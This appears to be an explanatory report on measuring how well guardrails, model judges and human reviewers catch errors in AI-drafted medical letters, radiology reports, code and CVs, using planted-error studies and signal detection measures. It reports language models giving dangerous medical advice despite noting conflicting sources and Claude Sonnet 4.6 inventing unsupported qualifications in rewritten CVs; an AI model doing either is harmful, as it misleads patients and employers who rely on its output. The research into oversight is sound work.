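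The models often acknowledged that the documents disagreed and gave dangerous advice anyway. In a sample that people rated, Qwen2.5-7B's final advice was dangerous in 13.6% of conversations where it had acknowledged the conflict and in 15.6% of those where it hadn't. A guardrail that checked for this acknowledgement would therefore be of little use. A grounding check might also pass the dangerous advice, because one of the retrieved documents supports it.

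### Language models as judges

A guardrail would need some medical knowledge to detect that the reply to the knee patient lacked a warning about a blood clot. A model judge has some, and it usually receives the question and any source documents along with the draft.

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, just as two processors of the same type can in a cockpit. The MHRA calls this "circularity" and wants more research on it before deciding how much weight to give evidence from judges. The most direct way to test a judge is to plant errors in good text and count how many it finds.

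Planted errors have to be realistic, or the test will be too easy. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives instructions for planting errors that rule out changes that only replace one word with a synonym. For an omission, the missing finding must matter to the patient's care, and the report must still read naturally without it. The draft reply to the knee patient would meet both conditions.

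Philips ran a test of this kind in the MHRA's pilot. The company is developing software that writes the "impression", the short summary of a radiology report that many doctors rely on. A model judge scored impressions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness. To test the judge, Philips took 20 real reports and 20 artificial ones and applied five types of error to each, which made 200 faulty reports. The errors were swapping left and right, replacing one organ with another, and negating, inserting or deleting a finding.

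MHRA's account of the test doesn't give the number of planted errors that the judge caught. It states only that the judge showed promise and needs refinement to identify clinically significant errors better. It does report how often two radiologists agreed with the judge's scores for 70 impressions:

| What the judge scored | Radiologists agreed with the score |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 (84%) |
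| Groundedness | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 (65%) |

Agreement between the judge and the radiologists was lowest for completeness, the score that ought to expose omissions. This was partly because the judge tended to treat missing information as a failure of groundedness, while the radiologists counted it under completeness. The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that included recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. Some impressions recommended surgery, which a radiologist would not usually do.

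These percentages can't replace the missing detection rate. The judge gave most impressions a high score, often 9. If most impressions are good, a judge that scores this way will usually agree with radiologists but do little to identify the bad ones.

A larger study, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, does give detection rates. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) took 256 radiology reports and made four faulty copies of each, with a different type of error in each copy. They then asked two language models whether each of the 1,024 copies contained an error. Hospitals have good reason to want help with this checking, since senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*.

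GPT-4.1 missed 33.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 missed 46%. Combining the study's results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports gives these miss rates for each type of error:

| Type of error | Example | GPT-4.1 missed | Llama 3.3 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion moves from the right side of the brain to the left | 32% | 48% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 59% | 69% |
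| Inconsistent diagnosis | A stable cancer becomes a progressive one | 21% | 33% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | An urgent scan after a normal result | 22% | 34% |

Both models did worst on the impossible findings, such as metal calcifications, although the researchers expected any radiologist to spot such errors immediately. An inappropriate recommendation conflicts with another part of the report, so a model can find it by comparing the two passages. Detecting metal calcifications as an error requires knowledge about the body that isn't in the report.

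Some errors may be impossible to detect from the text alone. If a report mentions the side of a lesion only once and gets it wrong, nothing else in the report contradicts it, so somebody would have to look at the scan to find the error.

The study has two limits. The researchers used plain instructions with no examples, and both models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so a current model with better instructions may miss fewer errors. They also showed the models only faulty reports, so a hospital can't learn from the study how many good reports the same check would delay.

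False alarms were the more visible problem in the study of misleading documents by Yu and colleagues. The study measured its results with a small model judge, which rated each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe), with 2 or more counting as dangerous. People who rated 194 of the same answers found 13% dangerous, while the judge had put the figure at 41%. The judge often misclassified a discussion of a risk, or a refusal to give harmful advice, as harmful advice.

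The judge missed nearly four in ten of the dangerous answers, even though it raised three times as many alarms as it should have. People considered 26 of the 194 answers dangerous and 168 safe. The judge flagged 80 answers, including 38% of the safe ones, or about 64. The other 16 or so alarms were correct, so the judge missed about 10 of the 26 dangerous answers.

The judge's mistakes also changed one of the study's findings. According to the judge, Mistral-7B's rate of dangerous advice rose from 18% to 57% when the researchers told it to resolve contradictions before answering. People who rated a sample of the answers put the rate at 6% without the instruction and 5% with it. A developer who trusted the judge would have rejected a harmless change.

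This judge was tiny by current standards, and the researchers used it to score an experiment, not to screen answers for real users. A larger judge did better, but its 24% false alarm rate would still block about a quarter of good answers. Some developers have several judges vote on each answer, which reduces random errors but doesn't catch mistakes that all the judges make.

RealHarm, published in 2025 by researchers at the AI testing company Giskard, tested guardrails on failures that companies have actually had, rather than on planted errors or invented conversations. It collected publicly reported incidents, ran existing guardrails and content filters on the conversations to see whether they would have prevented the incidents, and found a significant gap in protection. Misinformation was the most common type of hazard in the collection.

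Many content filters look for material such as threats, hate speech and instructions for making weapons, so they can miss misinformation, which often contains none of these. The Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares was polite and inoffensive. A guardrail would have had to compare the answer with the airline's own page on the subject to stop it.

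## How user studies plant errors and count what people miss

Drafts that get past the guardrail go to the nurse, and the clinic can't tell from its records how many bad ones the nurse sends on. Watching the nurse wouldn't reveal the number either, because the observer would first have to know which drafts were bad. Researchers therefore plant the errors themselves, so they know where each one is and can count how many a person misses.

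### Building the test

These studies start with a task that participants might do in their own jobs, such as answering patients' messages. The task has to contain everything they need to find the error. If the knee patient had not mentioned her operation, a nurse's failure to think of a blood clot would not count as a missed error. Peh and colleagues, who test how well job candidates check AI-assisted work, also make sure the materials don't hint at what candidates should notice.

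The researchers then plant errors of a known kind. Asking a language model to make the mistake doesn't work well. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. Their software now inserts each error after the model has replied. It either adds content that the source doesn't contain or leaves something out, since earlier research found both kinds of error to be common in machine-written summaries.

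Severity also matters, because missing a blood clot is far more serious than missing a misspelt greeting. Peh and colleagues call an error in delivered work serious if it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, a marker can point to it, and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. The last condition is also useful outside job tests, because doctors overlook things in letters they write themselves. A study therefore needs a comparison group without AI drafts to show how many of the misses come from relying on the drafts.

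Next, the researchers mix the faulty outputs with correct ones, some of which should look odd. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a candidate who strikes out everything unusual does badly.

Participants usually don't know that researchers have planted errors. In *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) told experts that the system could be wrong and that they should verify its scores. The researchers didn't mention that they had deliberately altered some scores, and the altered scores looked the same as the rest.

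Finally, the researchers record what participants do and decide what counts as catching an error. This decision can greatly change the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python programs with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the study's automatic checks did not detect. One program was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal it.

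The researchers followed 71 attempts at these tasks through several stages:

| How far the participant got | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The success rate for these attempts would be 92% if any extra checking counted as success, but 39% if only working repairs counted. In five attempts, the participant had the output that revealed the defect on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

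### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) applied the design to patient messages in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts were faulty, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it to an imaginary patient.

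Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, much like the reply to the knee patient. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

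Finding these errors takes different kinds of checking. A careful reader can find the misspelt medicine from the draft alone, and so could software with a list of drug names. A physician has to know the current guidance to find the outdated vaccine advice, and has to check the other two drafts against the patient's message.

For each of the four faulty drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and on average a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the drafts. Only five physicians addressed the child's ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four drafts.

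Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed the error in each draft, another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. If Biro and colleagues had counted any edit as a catch, the miss rate for each draft would have been 35–45% instead of 65–75%. A hospital that monitors its staff by counting edited drafts would undercount missed errors in the same way.

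After the exercise, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% considered them trustworthy. All but one had sent at least one unsafe or incorrect reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. Their opinion of the drafts as a whole is understandable, since 14 of the 18 were sound. But this also means that a hospital can't find out how many errors its staff miss by asking them whether the tool is safe.

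These figures are imprecise because so few physicians took part. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 (65%) runs from about 43% to 82%, and for 15 out of 20 (75%) from about 53% to 89%. The intervals overlap so much that the study can't show whether the ketoacidosis draft was harder to correct than the others.

Testing more physicians would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't show how people handle other kinds of errors. The four planted errors are a small sample of the errors a letter can contain. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and only 8% in another, although pilot sessions had given no sign that the tasks differed so much. If the researchers had used only one of those tasks, their conclusion about how well people fix defects would have depended on which one they chose.

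All 20 physicians had AI drafts, so the results also don't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. The study is good evidence that physicians miss many errors when reviewing drafts, but weaker evidence that the drafts caused them to miss those errors.

### Counting false alarms as well

Like an overly strict guardrail, a physician who rejected every draft would catch all four errors, so false alarms have to count here too. The usual way to combine the two rates is a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"):

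d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is one minus the miss rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A reviewer who stops 90% of drafts at random stops 90% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones, so the two z values are equal and d′, the difference between them, is zero.

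Suppose two nurses review the clinic's drafts:

| | Bad drafts caught | Good drafts stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 |
| Nurse B | 60% | 10% | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 |

Nurse A catches more errors, but nurse B is better at telling good drafts from bad ones. If nurse B became as suspicious as nurse A and stopped 40% of the good drafts, nurse B would catch 90% of the bad ones with the same d′ of 1.53.

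The *criterion* is a separate quantity that measures how readily a reviewer stops a draft. Peh and colleagues calculate it as minus half the sum of the two z values. It is −0.29 for nurse A and 0.51 for nurse B, which means that nurse B needs more evidence before stopping a draft. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends measuring both quantities in studies of AI-assisted decisions. For example, a new screen layout might make people accept weaker evidence, and a study that reported only accuracy could miss the change.

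In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, an AI system scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. The researchers then changed 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points. Twelve experts scored the videos themselves before seeing these scores, then recorded how far they agreed with each one. The researchers later dropped eight of the altered scores, for example because the experts' own scores were too divided to establish that the altered one was wrong. The analysis compared the remaining 26 with 80 scores that were about right.

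Given one planted error and one sound score, the experts agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the agreement ratings for both kinds of score follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(77%), or about 1.04, slightly below nurse A's. The 77% figure doesn't give a criterion, because it doesn't show how strongly an expert had to disagree with a score before rejecting it.

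These experts had an advantage over the physicians because they had scored every video themselves before seeing the AI's assessment. A nurse who is shown a finished draft has usually not written their own reply to compare it with.

The physicians' d′ can't be calculated because neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project reports how often they needlessly edited the 14 sound drafts. A physician who catches a third of the errors has a d′ of 1.21 if they needlessly correct 5% of the sound drafts, but a d′ of zero if they correct a third of them. At zero, the physician is no more likely to correct a draft with an error than a sound one.

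False alarms are also harder to count in letters than in scores, because a doctor may add a patient's first name or shorten a paragraph without thinking the text was wrong. Peh and colleagues count a false alarm only when the reviewer changes a true statement, and a study of patient letters would need a similar rule.

Four planted errors are also too few to score an individual. A physician who catches all four has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The standard remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives a rate of 90% (4.5 out of 5) for a physician who catches all four and 70% for one who catches three. Missing one error therefore lowers d′ by about 0.76, half of nurse B's score. Peh and colleagues advise combining results from several tasks.

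### What happens when errors are rare

Four faulty drafts in 18 is a base rate of 22%. Real rates vary with the model and the messages, but may be much lower. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including one that tested GPT-4 on 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Ordinary messages about appointments and repeat prescriptions should produce fewer such drafts.

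Researchers plant errors at high rates to keep studies short. If 1% of drafts were faulty, a physician would have to read 400 of them to see four errors, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes per draft.

A reviewer who wants to keep costs down should behave differently at the two rates. Leaving aside the benefits of correct decisions, the formula that Peh and colleagues give for the best threshold becomes:

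threshold = (good drafts ÷ bad drafts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The threshold is the strength of evidence that a reviewer should require before stopping a draft, and it rises in proportion to the ratio of good drafts to bad ones. With 14 good drafts and 4 bad ones, that ratio is 3.5. With 99 good drafts for each bad one, it is 99, so the reviewer should require about 28 times as much evidence if nothing else changes.

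For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold depends on the base rate of errors. At a base rate of 22%, a reviewer using the best threshold misses 6% of errors and stops 32% of good drafts. At 1%, the reviewer misses 56% and stops 2%. The reviewer is equally able to tell good drafts from faulty ones in both cases, but when so few are faulty, stopping nearly a third of all drafts would do more harm than missing more errors.

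People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. The first evidence came from visual search, in which someone looks for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites experiments that also found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

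People's chance of missing a target seems to depend on how rare that target is, as well as on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A nurse who often corrects wrong opening hours may still be poorly prepared to notice a missing blood clot warning.

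Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them on average. Combining the votes of up to seven students raised this miss rate. A majority vote usually improves on a single judgment, but if each voter is more likely than not to miss a cell, the majority is even more likely to miss it.

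How far these results apply to AI-written text depends partly on why people miss rare targets. One explanation is haste. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, observers can get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and respond before they have finished looking. A nurse who reads a whole letter is less likely to make this mistake. Another explanation is that attention drifts, which is the conclusion of *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. A nurse's attention can drift at least as easily while reading dozens of similar letters.

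The visual experiments also can't address omissions, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to look at, whereas a weapon in a suitcase is visible to anyone who looks at the right spot.

Direct tests on AI-written text are hard to find. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes fairly close. It varied how many errors participants saw, but it used bids to measure their willingness to use the tool and did not measure how many errors they caught. A direct test would give two groups of physicians the same four faulty drafts, mixed with 14 sound drafts for one group and several hundred for the other.

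Biro and colleagues wrote that the large share of sound drafts in their study "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a decline in attention over time. If they are right, physicians who see one faulty draft in a hundred probably miss more than two thirds of the faulty drafts, other things being equal.

Motivation could have a similar effect. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as an AI system becomes more reliable, organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A nurse who only skims each letter will still almost always be right, so the clinic has little to reward or correct.

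Planting errors can change how alert people are. On a commercial platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but varied it in the practice images, on which people received feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed one. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a proposal that companies occasionally insert errors into AI output and tell the whole team how many their reviewers caught. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment modelled on breast screening in which inserting extra images with known targets did not improve detection compared with having two people check each case.

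### A test and a working day

Besides the difference in base rate, physicians in the simulation had to review a draft for every message, whereas clinicians in daily work can ignore the draft and write a reply from scratch. Hu and colleagues list three pilots in working clinics where staff used only 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the AI drafts. In the second pilot, just 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing.

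A faulty draft can harm a patient only if a clinician uses it. If clinicians use 20 out of every 100 faulty drafts and miss the error in two thirds of those, about 13 errors reach patients, compared with about 67 if they used all 100. This calculation assumes that clinicians are as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one, which is doubtful because they will tend to discard the obviously bad drafts and keep the ones that read well.

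The pilots all used GPT-4, a model from 2023. In one pilot, use of the drafts later rose from 17.5% to 36%. As the drafts improve and clinicians use more of them, daily work will resemble the simulation more closely.

Studies of live work show what clinicians really do, but nobody has marked the errors in advance, and planting one in a real patient's letter could hurt the patient. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, that holds 6,941 real messages from older patients and lets staff try AI drafts on them without touching the hospital's live records. They tested whether the system worked, not how many errors staff catch, but researchers could plant errors in a copy like this without putting patients at risk.

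Participants may also guess that the study is a test. In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed before giving them three more. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task had "made me think there might be a trap", and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice may account for some of the improvement. But participants who suspect a trap from the start will presumably be more careful than usual, so a study with many of them would undercount the errors people normally miss.

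Low stakes have the opposite effect. Another participant in the same experiment put in less effort because the tasks didn't feel important. The physicians who sent letters to imaginary patients may have felt the same, and the results don't show which influence was stronger. Researchers can at least ask participants afterwards what they thought the study's purpose was, and check whether those who guessed it caught more errors.

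### Who decides that an answer is acceptable

Every count of hits and false alarms depends on an answer key that someone has to write. This is easy for a misspelt medicine name, but whether a piece of advice counts as an error depends on who will follow it.

In *Safe for Whom*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how much a safety rating changes when the rater knows the user's circumstances. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A rater then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with a profile at each level of vulnerability.

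One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The advice in the answer was to eat slightly less than usual and lose no more than one or two pounds a week. This is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The average scores for GPT-5 follow the same pattern:

| Rater's information | Health advice | Financial advice |
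|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability user | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| High-vulnerability user | 3.0 | 3.2 |

On this scale, 5 is "safe" and 3 is "somewhat unsafe". The other two models' scores fell by about as much.

OpenAI's o3, itself a language model, rated the answers, and the researchers did not check its scores against those of human experts. A model given a profile that mentions debts and illnesses may rate an answer lower simply because the profile sounds worrying, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The direction is easier to believe, because readers can see the problem in the anorexia example without a model's rating.

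Kempermann and colleagues also tried adding some of the user's circumstances to the question, as a real user might. With up to five facts included, scores for the answers to highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. These answers still scored about a point lower when the rater saw the full profile than when it didn't.

The answer key for a planted-error study can go wrong in the same way. Someone who reads the reply to the knee patient but not her message would mark the reply as sound. A nurse who stopped that reply because of the operation would then be recorded as raising a false alarm, and a nurse who sent it would be recorded as correct. When Gleason and colleagues demonstrated their system to physicians, a nurse and patient advocates, the feedback included a request for more information about each patient so that users could judge the AI's output.

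AI can also influence the answer key directly. In the study of teaching videos, a researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' scores, their discussion and the AI's own comments. The AI's scores differed from this reference by 0.55 points on average, but by 0.85 from a consensus of the experts' first scores, given before they saw any AI output. The middle-ranking expert differed from that consensus by 0.87 points, so the AI was about as accurate as a typical expert when judged against the consensus, but looked considerably better when judged against the reference. Dong and colleagues recognised the problem and used the consensus for their main comparison.

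## What studies find in medicine, hiring, programming and other work

The study by Biro and colleagues had no comparison group without AI drafts. Other experiments compare people who received wrong advice with people who received good advice or none, and their results vary widely. Intensive care doctors let through 17% of dangerous drug doses, while radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses repeated the model's mistake up to 80% of the time.

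### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half the physicians had access to recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

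Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in then scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group had sound advice in half of its cases. If that group did as well on those cases as the first group did, it chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because consulting the model was optional and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

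The trial compares wrong advice with good advice, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get. To isolate the harm, researchers need to know what each physician would have answered alone. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) answered each question before seeing the model's answer and could then change their minds. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up 35.4% of the time. (They gave it up far more often when the wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it.)

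The model nevertheless raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because it corrected more errors than it caused. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss that its doctors would not have made some of the remaining errors alone.

People can also make the same mistake as a model without being misled by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they couldn't. The suggestion may therefore account for only 17 of the 57 percentage points, and that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

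That caution applies to a larger experiment with errors that nobody planted. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer, mistakes included, in one of three formats:

| Format of GPT-4's answer | Cases GPT-4 got wrong (of 20) | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
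|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 7 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |

For the list of five, the table counts GPT-4's answer as wrong if the first diagnosis was wrong. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

Radiologists who saw a list of alternatives from GPT-4 repeated its mistakes most often, even though such a list ought to encourage doubt. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and a few especially convincing mistakes could explain much of the difference. Only the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were clearly more accurate than those working alone, by 12.2 percentage points.

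### How much expertise helps

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested whether training protects against wrong AI estimates. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong, typically by around 41 percentage points. The residents recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

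| Residents | Correct recommendation with a sound estimate | Correct recommendation with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, were almost unaffected. Among the early-stage residents, a falsely low estimate roughly halved the number of correct decisions about cancers. Each group had only ten residents, and each figure for cancers comes from 25 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

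*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which experience gave much less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In the newer study, residents saw wrong estimates about half the time, so the advanced residents had many chances to learn that the estimates were unreliable. The residents also read written findings, and someone who knows which findings call for a biopsy can ignore a percentage printed underneath, while a mammogram leaves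 more room for doubt about what the reader is seeing.

Nurses matter most for a clinic like the knee patient's, but there is less evidence about them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Those rates give a d′ of about 0.97, slightly below nurse A's in the earlier example. More than half the recommendations in the study were wrong. Nurses see far fewer bad drafts in daily work, so they might well accept a larger share of them there.

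### Letters to patients and clinical notes

In the study of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts could have caused severe harm or death. The study also found that drafts influence what doctors write even when the doctors edit them. The researchers compared replies that six radiation oncologists wrote themselves with GPT-4's drafts and with drafts that the oncologists had edited.

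Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* found that 58% of GPT-4's drafts were safe to send unedited. The medical facts were usually right, and errors tended to come from misjudging the patient's situation, including its urgency, as in the reply to the knee patient.

The replies that the oncologists wrote themselves differed significantly in content from both the drafts and the edited drafts. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. Hu and colleagues, summarizing this study in their review, add that GPT-4's replies contained more education and fewer direct instructions to act. If edited replies keep that balance, patients may learn more about a symptom but be less likely to be told to come in that day.

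GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones probably write fewer dangerous drafts. The anchoring is less likely to have disappeared, because it concerns how people edit text. But it doesn't show how often doctors miss errors, since a doctor can stay close to a draft and still correct its one dangerous sentence.

There is even less evidence on missed errors in clinical notes, although many doctors now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the note. Most studies look at what clinicians change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 appointments and found that clinicians most often edited orders such as laboratory tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They changed style far less often (7.2%), so they were clearly reading for substance. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*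 reports that clinicians edited most notes before signing them.

But a record of edits leaves out every error the clinician didn't notice, and asking clinicians to look for errors has the same weakness. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used such software for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for hallucinations, omissions, bias and material that didn't belong there. A physician who had forgotten a symptom the patient mentioned would probably not notice its absence from the note, so the survey would record no omission. To count missed errors, somebody else would have to compare the signed note with a recording of the appointment.

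### Inventions in rewritten CVs

Recruiters and job applicants use language models to tailor CVs to job advertisements. The software may then write interview questions from the new CV, so a qualification invented in the first step is treated as real in the next. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) measured how often this happens and how much of it a reviewer catches.

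The experiment used ten invented CVs and two job advertisements for each. In each of three arrangements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote every CV three times for each advertisement, producing 60 rewritten CVs per arrangement. A model judge from a different company then compared each rewritten CV with a list of what the candidate had and hadn't done.

With ordinary instructions, 58 of the 60 CVs contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 6.8 per CV. The second arrangement used strict instructions not to add anything. Takano calls these instructions a guardrail, although they don't check the output. They cut the average by 86%, to 0.92, but half of the CVs still contained an unsupported claim.

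In the third arrangement, the model received the ordinary instructions and a person corrected the CVs. Again 58 of the 60 were faulty before review. Only 14 of those came out clean, and the reviewer introduced an error into one of the two CVs that had been clean. There was just one reviewer, Takano, who had also designed the test. How many errors survived depended on their type:

| Type of unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Survived |
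|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Skill or credential from a list of things the candidate lacks | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| Altered claim, such as a bigger role | 94 | 34 | 36% |
| Dropped qualifier, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Other new claim | 244 | 111 | 45% |
| All types | 413 | 169 | 41% |

The same review therefore has a miss rate of 41% per claim and 76% per CV (44 of 58). The per-CV rate is the relevant one for an employer who needs a CV to be entirely true. When a document contains seven errors, a reviewer who catches most of them will still usually approve it with at least one error left in.

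The original CVs had no names, so an invented name at the top was hard to overlook. But if "basic Spanish" becomes "Spanish", the new wording looks normal, so the reviewer has to compare it with the original to notice the change. The reviewer had a list of the candidate's true claims and a fixed order for checking them, which is more help than most recruiters get.

The checklist seems to have helped. Each advertisement asked for something the candidate lacked, and the share of rewritten CVs implying that the candidate had it fell from 47% before review to 2% after. The last step on the checklist was to go through the advertisement's requirements one by one, so the reviewer was looking for this kind of invention.

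The results for subtle errors are the least certain. In a check of 20 CVs, the model judge got 18 right, and its mistakes involved borderline exaggerations, which fall into the largest groups in the table. A study with one reviewer also can't show how much reviewers differ.

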